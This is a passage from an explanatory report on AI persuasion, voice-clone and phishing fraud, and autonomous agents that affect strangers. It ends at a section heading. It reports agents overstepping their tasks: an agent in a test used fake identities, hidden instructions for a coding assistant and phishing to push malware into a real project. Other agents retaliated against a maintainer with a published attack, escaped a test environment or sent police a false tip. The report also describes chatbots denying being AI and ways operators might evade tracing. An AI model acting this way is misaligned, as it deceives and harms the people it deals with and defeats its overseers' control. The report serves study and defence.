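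The research summary *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of AI-written reply. The models wrote generic replies from the post alone. For personalized replies, another model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their past posts and comments. The third kind imitated earlier replies that had won deltas, which users award to replies that change their view. The software wrote 16 candidates for each post, a model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

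The researchers reported that personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, imitations 9% and human replies 3%. They also reported that no user had suggested that AI might have written the comments.

These figures are weak evidence that AI argues six times better than people. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but dropped those that users later deleted, which left 478. They compared the best of 16 drafts with whatever ordinary users wrote, and users give up nothing by awarding a delta. Some replies also relied on invented experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Users persuaded by these stories had no way to discover that they were invented.

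The moderators condemned the experiment because the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against AI comments. The researchers apologized for breaking the rule but argued the subject was important enough to justify it, and disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university called the risks minimal and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

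The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so they were open to persuasion, but they had agreed to hear it from people, under rules that were supposed to keep AI out. Reddit's spam filters enforced this better than readers did. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's report, mentions that the filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts.

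### Can readers tell?

Most people can't recognize AI text by reading it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI. They were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, but few of the voters a campaign contacts will have that skill.

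Conversation doesn't seem to help people much in telling AI from humans. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked on tasks by text in groups of three. Afterwards, they labeled AI teammates as human 358 times and as AI 217 times, and mistook human teammates for AI 245 times.

Suspecting everyone is a poor way to resist targeted persuasion. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of people whose discussion included no AI believed that one of the participants was an AI. A voter who treats every stranger as a bot would avoid some persuasion, but she would also dismiss real people who had accurate information to share.

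### Labels and warnings

With a disclosure label, she would not have to guess whether she is talking to an AI. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label on 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it.

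| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label alone made no meaningful difference. Nearly everyone had already realized they were talking to AI, so the label added little. But *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same result for written messages, where authorship is less obvious. Almost 95% of the participants who saw an authorship label believed it, yet the messages were just as persuasive. Apparently, people see no reason to reject an argument when they learn that AI wrote it, but they do when they learn that someone told the AI to persuade them.

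A warning about AI persuasion may not need to say which side the AI will take. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants, just before a chat, that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present one side. The warnings roughly halved the change in opinion, and adding which side the model would take made no significant difference. This is encouraging for the voter, who could learn the general lesson without any help from the campaign. But the experiments don't show whether she would still benefit from a warning she read months ago.

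Warnings can also fail. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Labels warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but they remained just as sure that they were right and no more willing to make amends. A warning probably works best when it prompts people to argue back, and they have little reason to argue with someone who agrees with them. An agent that flatters the voter before mentioning rent control might therefore persuade them despite a warning that would work against a blunter agent.

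### Warnings during the conversation

The largest reduction comes from an interface called DISARM, which comments on a conversation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI agent for advice on a topic such as managing money, and the agent secretly tried to push them towards a harmful belief. For 238 of them, DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase, explained how it might work on the reader and named the hidden aim behind it.

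Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal on a scale of 100. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

The voter can't get this protection from a hostile campaign, because DISARM took its tags from the agent's plan, where the agent recorded each tactic before using it. Smith and colleagues also tried using a language model to detect tactics from the text alone, but its answers matched those of human annotators little better than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The participants were also seeking advice, so the result may not apply to people an agent approaches uninvited.

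Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people of manipulation while making it seem safe to continue. Their data give some grounds for this concern, since even with the warnings, 40.5% of participants' messages showed no resistance, and people's intention to follow the advice fell less than their trust in the agent. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warnings would have made them leave. AI persuades best in long conversations, so a good warning would make it easy to leave, for example by offering a source other than the agent.

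### Moving to closed groups

The Reddit users could also move their debates to a private group. Direct evidence on whether this works is scarce, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI has to get past checks on who may join. The persuaders they tested were also strangers, so an AI's advantage may shrink against friends whom people already trust.

A group that admits anyone with an invitation gains less. If 1 in 100 newcomers is a disguised agent, a group of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 500 almost certainly does. Readers in small teams did poorly, which suggests that the other members wouldn't notice the agent. Admitting only people a member has met in person is safer, though a member can still paste in an AI's argument or repeat one that persuaded them elsewhere.

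How much a group loses by excluding strangers depends on what its members want from it. A family chat loses little, but r/ChangeMyView exists so that strangers can challenge one another's views. If it excluded strangers, its users would protect themselves by giving up what they came for, like the employee who stops joking.

### How much personal data adds

The evidence that AI persuades well is much stronger than the evidence that personal information makes it more persuasive. The best-known result in favor of targeting comes from Salvi and colleagues, who had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. Because that comparison changes both the persuader and the data, it can't show how much the data contributed.

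Tailoring looks less effective in tests that keep the persuader the same. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than a single generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A campaign that misjudges a voter may therefore be less persuasive than if it had sent a generic message.

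In the Reddit experiment, personalized replies did only about one percentage point better than generic ones. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly eight points either way, so the experiment doesn't rule out either a useful advantage or a disadvantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization.

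For now, hiding personal details probably does more to keep a campaign from finding the voter than to make its arguments less persuasive. But the Reddit profiles contained only five guessed attributes. An agent that had read years of her private messages would know what she fears and whose opinion she respects, and a test based on age, gender and politics can't show how well it could use that knowledge to persuade her.

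## Fraud and impersonation: checking who is asking

A fraudster phones a grandfather using a clone of his granddaughter's voice, made from videos she had posted online. The caller seems to be crying and says she has caused a car accident and needs $9,000 for bail within the hour. The fraudster is the operator, and the affected people are the grandfather and his granddaughter, who doesn't know that anyone is using her voice.

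Weighing arguments can help a voter resist a campaign, but it won't help a grandfather who gets a call that seems to be from his granddaughter, in custody and asking for bail money. Bail is a good reason to send money, and the call is a fraud only because the caller isn't her. He can try to judge from the call whether it is really her, or he can check in a way that doesn't depend on how the caller sounds.

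### What AI changes for the fraudster

Fraudsters impersonated grandchildren long before voice cloning, relying on crying and a bad phone line to disguise their voices. AI makes each attempt less work, because software can write or speak a different message to every person on a list, perhaps one bought from a data broker. It also removes the clumsy language that used to give foreign fraudsters away, and it can imitate a familiar voice or face and keep up a friendly conversation for weeks.

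For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced or tricked into the job. From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they spoke to in that period had used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. The compounds also routinely used face-swapping software for short "verification" video calls.

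*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that cheaper messages are not necessarily more convincing. But a fraudster who pays almost nothing per message can profit even if very few people respond.

### How much fraud the FBI can attribute to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to separately count complaints that mention AI. Those 22,364 complaints accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of about $20.9 billion in reported losses.

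| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mentioned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Fake or hijacked business email | $3.0 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |

Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams like the call to the grandfather. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but suffered 39% of the losses, about $112,000 per complaint.

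These figures measure what victims noticed and reported, not how often criminals used AI. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion shows that many victims of investment fraud don't realize how far AI was involved. That is likely, given how widely the compounds use AI, but the gap would also exist if most of these frauds had used none. Some victims may also suspect AI where there was none. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 4.3%, and without a count for 2024, the figure can't show a trend.

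### Recognizing a cloned voice

The grandfather's first defense is to judge the voice by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested how well this works in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and recruited 604 listeners for two experiments.

In the first, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They didn't know some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

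In the second, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Even knowing that some voices were fake, they accepted about four in ten clones as real and rejected about a third of the real voices.

The clips were short, averaging about five seconds, and listeners did somewhat better with longer ones. The speakers were also strangers, whereas the grandfather has known his granddaughter all her life. But familiarity may help less than he expects. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies. Five found accuracy between 60% and 80%, but several others found less. In one of these, listeners heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognized it as fake only 37% of the time. They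 could also answer "no idea", so 37% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing.

Newer experiments are no more encouraging. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by humans and half by AI. They were right only 37.5% of the time, often with moderate to high confidence. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. With so few voices, the score may be unusually low. Listeners said they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had.

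Training might improve on this, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found only minimal improvement after 30 people listened to labeled examples for about 12 minutes.

The grandfather needs to know who is asking for the money, and recognizing an AI voice wouldn't tell him that, even if he could do it every time. The human readers in the test by Bhatti and colleagues were also reading scam scripts, and a bank may use an artificial voice for its own calls.

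### Recognizing a fraudulent email

Phishing emails trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away information. People have long tried to spot them by their spelling mistakes, odd phrasing and impersonal greetings, but by 2024, AI could write emails without these flaws. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails that AI had researched and written without human help. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for the control group's emails.

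*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to join a study of email behavior. Each received one to three emails, 268 in total. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, each on one email, and immediately saw a page saying that the email was part of the study.

The emails behind the 11% result came from templates and were not tailored to each recipient, so the result doesn't show that AI had become worse at phishing since the test that got 54%. Heiding and Lermen suspect that the volunteers were more careful than usual because they knew there was a study and got several messages within days. On the other hand, someone who clicks a link has not necessarily lost money. The study also had no group that received emails written by people, so it doesn't show how much difference AI made.

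Personalization makes errors even less useful as a warning. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails with ones that a language model had written from public social media posts. Although participants had moderate knowledge of phishing, they found the AI-written emails less suspicious. Among the AI-written emails, those with better personalization and more credible senders aroused less suspicion. Someone who has learned to distrust generic greetings such as "Dear customer" may therefore be more inclined to trust an email that mentions a personal detail, such as her dog.

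### A week of courtship

Romance fraud takes longer. Workers in the compounds send many messages, befriend whoever replies, and then hand the victim to a senior colleague, who persuades them to put money into a fake investment. In one division that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of text.

To test whether AI could do this work, the researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that made typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night. The conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

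Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. They trusted the AI significantly more and sent it most of their messages. One volunteer suspected the truth and asked, but believed the agent's story about typing between work projects.

The experiment was small, and the partners recommended different apps, so the apps could explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, not experienced fraudsters. Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over savings. The result does show that AI models now well out of date could sustain a false friendship for a week. Insiders said in 2024 and 2025 that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to models.

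Asking "Are you an AI?" offered no protection in tests by Gressel and colleagues. They put five versions of the question to models from three companies, 20 times each, and every model kept up the human persona it had been told to adopt. They suggest setting tasks that people do better than AI, such as certain kinds of counting. But newer models may pass such a test, and a trafficked worker typing the messages would also pass because the test only detects AI.

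### Protections that don't depend on spotting the fake

The table applies the seven questions to five things the grandfather could do. A credit freeze blocks most lenders from seeing a person's credit file, so they are unlikely to open an account in that person's name.

| Question | Spotting errors | Calling back on a known number | Family code word | Credit freeze | Not answering strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
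| Does he know of it? | Yes, but the signs he knows may be out of date | Usually | Only if his family has agreed on one | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Do the rules permit it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it is free in the US | Yes |
| What does it cost? | Attention on every call | A few anxious minutes | One conversation, and remembering the word | Lifting the freeze before he borrows | Missed calls from a hospital or a courier |
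| Does it work? | Poorly | Yes, even against a perfect clone | Yes, while the word stays secret | Yes, but only against new credit | Only if the call shows up as a stranger's |
| Does it draw attention? | No | The caller may press him to stay on the line | No | No | No |
| Does it depend on others? | No | On his granddaughter, who must pick up | On his granddaughter, who must remember the word | On the credit bureaus | On the phone network, which may show a false number |
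| Does it cover data the operator already holds? | No, a few recordings are enough for a clone | Yes | Yes, unless the word is in a stolen message | Yes, stolen details are of less use | No |

Only the first check depends on detecting the fake. Better cloning gradually makes that check useless, but calling the granddaughter's own phone works as well now as it did before voice cloning. Her grandfather has to take the number from his own address book, because a caller can supply a false one. If she doesn't answer, he can try her parents or look up the police station's number himself.

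Calling a relative back fails if the fraudster controls her number. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets the phone company to move someone's number to another phone. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, so they are uncommon, but the risk is a reason to call a second relative before sending a large sum.

A code word is quicker, since he can ask for it during the call. The family should agree on it in person and avoid anything they have posted online, such as a pet's name. A granddaughter who really has had an accident may forget the word, so if the caller gets it wrong, he should call her back instead of accusing the caller. A code word doesn't protect him from a relative who knows it.

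*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) provides the best evidence for putting off a caller's request. Its 240 participants played a company secretary and took three calls from an AI phone agent. In one call, the agent tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct number. All the details were invented. Of the 60 people who had no warning, 46 gave the information away, as did 20 of the 60 who had the strongest warning.

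Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 offered to pass the call to a colleague or asked for an email to the company's general address, without refusing or accusing the caller of lying. The agent hung up, and they never had to work out whether the caller was genuine. Giving away a fictional employer's password is easier than giving away one's own, so the success rates may be higher than they would be in real life. The experiment also didn't test a code word or a call to a known number.

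Neither of these helps someone whom a fraudster is courting, because the new friend is invented and there is no real person to call. A video call is poor proof when face-swapping is routine, and so is a successful withdrawal from the investment site, since fraudsters often pay out small sums early to win trust. Ignoring the first "wrong number" text would work, but she would also miss any real friendship that might begin that way. She gives up less by never investing through someone she hasn't met in person, and that rule works however convincing the friend is.

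### When the bank really is calling

Ignoring every unexpected call is also risky, because some are real warnings. The FBI's Operation Level Up contacts people in the middle of a cryptocurrency fraud, often before they know it. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the operation has notified more than 8,000 victims. Fraudsters also impersonate the FBI's IC3, so a victim who hears from the FBI has good reason to be suspicious, but also a lot to lose by hanging up and not following up.

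Suppose 1,000 customers get an unexpected call about a suspicious payment, 900 from the bank and 100 from fraudsters using cloned voices. These call numbers are invented, but the customers who judge by the voice tell real from cloned as well as the listeners in the second experiment by Barrington and colleagues.

| What the customers do | Scams believed | Real warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every call | 100 | 0 |
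| Trust their ears | 39 | 293 |
| Distrust every call and do nothing | 0 | 900 |
| Hang up and call the number on the card | 0 | 0 |

Customers who judge calls by how they sound reject 354, of which 293 (83%) are genuine. Because there are nine genuine warnings for every scam, distrusting every call is better than trusting every call only if a scam does more than nine times as much harm as a missed warning. Distrust would look much better if most of the calls were scams.

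Calling the bank avoids both errors, as long as customers get through and the staff can see the warning. If a bank keeps callers on hold for 40 minutes, some of them will go back to judging the call by how it sounds. The bank can make checking easier by keeping the queue for fraud calls short or by showing the same warning in its app.

### Fraud in someone else's name

Every protection so far gives the person a chance to act, but the granddaughter gets none because the fraudster never contacts her. In Maryland, someone used AI to make a recording in which a high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes how the school placed him on leave and police protected his home after threats. He could not have prevented this with anything he did on his own phone.

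Fraud against a bank can be just as invisible. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) mentions reports that cloned voices could get past the voice checks some banks used to identify callers. A customer who knows that her bank identifies her by voice can ask it to use another method. She can also set up a credit freeze in advance, which works without her being present. But a freeze protects only against new credit, not against someone who empties an account she already has. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $360 million.

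A bank may also stop a payment that the customer wants to make. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in the test by Heiding and Lermen told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

If nobody stops the payment, reimbursement depends largely on who made it. In the US, federal law limits a customer's loss when a thief moves money out of her account. She loses at most $50 if she reports a stolen card or code within two business days of finding out. After that she can lose up to $500, or more if she ignores her statements for more than 60 days. The grandfather generally has no such protection, because he sent the bail money himself.

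Since October 2024, British rules have required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The firm can deduct up to £100, and can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. If the grandfather transferred £7,000, he should get at least £6,900 back. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. The rules may also make banks delay more genuine payments, and some customers may take less care if they expect a refund.

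The British rules don't cover payments in cryptocurrency, which was involved in about three quarters of the losses in complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. They also don't cover cash or gold handed to a courier, a method that cost Americans $312 million in about 725 reported cases.

No reimbursement rule covers the principal either, because he lost his reputation and his family's safety. His protection depended on whether his employer and the people who threatened him checked the recording before acting on it.

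## Autonomous agents that deal with strangers

An AI agent can deceive or pressure a stranger even when its operator didn't intend it to, whereas the fraudulent calls to the grandfather all involve someone who wants his money. The operator gives the agent a task, and the agent decides as it works whom to contact and what to tell them. It may haggle with a woman who is selling her car, publish something about a person, or press someone to change a decision. It can also harm people it never contacts, as the calendar assistant harmed the team leader.

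Agents are spreading quickly in business software. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The forecast doesn't cover the personal agents that people run for themselves.

The best-documented cases of agents pressuring strangers come from open-source software, where anyone can read a project's code and propose a change. On GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, a proposed change is called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Agents can easily reach maintainers because maintainers' work depends on hearing from strangers.

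### A pull request from a stranger

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes a pull request that a GitHub user sent to the maintainer of a project called myNetwork in late July 2026. The maintainer also received emails urging him to approve it. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned him that the change contained a program for installing malware. The user replied that the code was left over from private testing, altered it and kept asking for approval. A second user then joined the discussion, claimed to have reviewed the change separately and recommended it.

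Both users were the same AI agent. Demir didn't know this, and he began to doubt his conclusion after both had answered him. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it couldn't do damage, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

The agent tried other methods too. It hid instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in a report it posted on another of his projects. It also emailed malicious downloads to him and another developer in an attempt to get login details that would let it approve the change itself.

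The operator was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The agent was supposed to break into a simulated network, but its instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. When the permitted methods failed, the agent found that a machine in the network contacted GitHub. It wrongly inferred that it could reach the machine by infecting the maintainer's projects, partly because his email domain appeared in the network's records.

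UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the incident doesn't show how often an agent sold to the public would behave this way. But UK AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

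Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The company had not seen this kind of manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. It considered the incident about as serious as one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model was more dishonest in the GitHub case, but it had tried the permitted methods first.

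### Telling the agent that its target is real

A maintainer might expect an agent to stop once it learns that he is a real person with no connection to its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at UK AISI, which replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added statements indicating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test, and let the agent continue.

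Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

After about four edits, the model usually said, correctly, when asked directly that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. While working, however, it often found reasons to treat the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in his project as a sign that he was an AI agent himself, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because every clearly invalid argument they found favored continuing. They caution that their evidence comes largely from the model's own reasoning and answers, which they can't verify.

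Anthropic ran its own replays, which suggest that timing matters. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Where the replay started | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | Nothing | The model began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early in the run | The model's earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | It began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | Nothing | It stopped by itself in 2% |
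| During the attack | The record now showed that the developers were real | It stopped by itself in 5% |

Anthropic's hypothesis is a kind of "momentum", in which the agent's notes and past actions imply that somebody has approved its course of action (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*). This fits the UK AISI result, since those replays began when the agent was about to submit the code.

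A maintainer first hears of the agent when its pull request arrives. By then, an appeal to the agent is probably too late to work. Neither team tested a message from the maintainer, but if statements in the agent's own notes had so little effect, a stranger's comment is unlikely to have more.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges with different targets and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate fell in Anthropic's newer models, from 60% of runs for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. It rose in OpenAI's newer models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

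The reason Anthropic's models improved is disputed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic partly credits better training, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized they were being tested. Whatever the reason, a maintainer usually can't tell which model he is dealing with.

### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

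Refusing an agent can also lead it to retaliate. In February 2026, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change proposed by an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, as Anthropic recounts on its Alignment Science Blog.

His refusal kept the code out of the project, but it drew attention to him, and he had no similar way to keep the article off the web. Blocking the agent's GitHub account would not remove a page published elsewhere. Anyone who searches for his name could find the article without knowing that an AI agent wrote it, or why. Other maintainers who hear of the case may hesitate to reject an agent's code.

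Anthropic describes the agent as autonomous. The target of an article by such an agent can rarely tell how much of it the operator asked for, which affects how he should respond. If the operator never wanted the article, a complaint might be enough to get it taken down, but an operator who ordered it would probably ignore him. He has to know who the operator is to find out which is the case.

### Knowing, finding, stopping, undoing and complaining

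Someone in this position needs five things from the people behind the agent. The maintainer of myNetwork got most of them, but largely because UK AISI noticed the problem and disclosed it.

| What the affected person needs | What happened in the UK incident |
|---|---|
| To know that it is an agent | The accounts posed as people, and Demir did not realize they were an agent |
| To find its operator | UK AISI contacted the people affected |
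| To stop it | The agent ran out of its allowance of text while still pressing for approval; UK AISI ended all test runs within an hour of a security alert |
| To have the act undone | GitHub and UK AISI removed what the agent had left behind |
| To complain | UK AISI published a report and arranged an independent review |

It matters that people know they are dealing with an agent, even though labeling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive in the persuasion experiments. Demir thought two people disagreed with him. If he had known that one agent controlled both accounts, he could have ignored the second opinion.

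An operator can also be slow to notice what its agent has done. Bot Mutiny mentions another test, in which a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines whether public documents about agents describe ways to meet such needs. It covers 63 documents published since 2020: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each document, Shi and DiFranzo recorded which functions of the software around the model were clearly visible.

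| Function | Documents in which it was clearly visible, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Control over which tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Monitoring traces, which record what it did | 37 |
| Where a person or a rule can stop it before it acts | 6 |
| A check on the result that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery, meaning a way to reverse or repair an action | 2 |
| Contestability, meaning a way to challenge an action | 1 |

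A trace helps an operator investigate, but the person affected usually can't see it. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may have a record of every step, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number for the action and nobody to ask for a correction. The operator may also be unable to undo the action fully, since it can restore an altered file but can't make people forget a message they have read.

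The audit measures only what is publicly visible, so a company may have a good complaints process that none of these documents mention. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample. Nearly three quarters were research papers, and researchers writing about how well an agent uses a web browser have little reason to describe a complaints form. The counts therefore don't show that 62 of 63 agents lack a complaints process. But affected people will find an unpublished process hard to use, because they don't know that it exists or where to complain.

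### Tracing an agent to an account

An agent's target often can't even tell which company's model the agent uses. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic. The connection to OpenAI became clear only when the two companies' investigations converged.

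Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make this connection faster. It relies on the fact that many agents send what they read to a model on an AI company's servers, and the company records which account made the request. If the myNetwork maintainer had reported the suspicious user, GitHub could have acted as follows:

1. GitHub posts a comment containing a unique marker, such as a random reference code, where the agent will read it, and notes the time.
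2. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to the companies that host AI models.
3. Each company searches its logs for the marker among the texts that its models received in that window.
4. A company that finds it looks up the account. It can then warn the operator, suspend the account or, if the law requires, hand over the details.

This works very well if the operator isn't trying to hide. In tests with conversations and hacking challenges, the researchers recovered every code that reached the model. Software that shortened web pages before the model read them cut out some codes, but visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

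An operator who wants to hide can rewrite every incoming message, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers in the meaning and style of a message, such as a caller's mood or way of speaking. For each conversation, they chose five of 30 markers at random, which allows 142,506 combinations. They counted a conversation as a match if software detected at least three of the five.

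| What the operator does to incoming messages | Marked conversations found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Rephrases them without knowing the list | 83.1% |
| Knows the list and rewrites each property on it | 19.2% |

Using nine markers made the method more robust, and the researchers still found 84.7% of marked conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. A fraudster's agent that lost so much of what its victims wrote would be worse at deceiving them. An operator could instead drop every conversation that contains many properties from the list, but in one test this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations.

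The difficulty is that the search also matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations at the setting in the table. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the time window, it would flag about 150 innocent ones and, at best, the one GitHub wanted. A stricter setting with nine markers would flag about 20 innocent ones but miss the right one about a fifth of the time. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for people to review, and a company that suspended every account on it would mostly punish the wrong customers. A random code avoids this problem because almost no other conversation would contain it.

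The tests of the method used artificial conversations, not a company's real logs. The method fails if the operator runs the model on its own computers. The marker also has to reach the agent. An agent that argues in a GitHub thread will read the next comment, but one that publishes an article and moves on may never see a marker unless somebody guesses where it will go next. The search leads only to an account, which could be stolen or in a false name. Affected people can't start the search themselves, because AI companies would accept requests only from authorized bodies such as the police or a platform's abuse team.

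### Blocking, closing the project and proof of personhood

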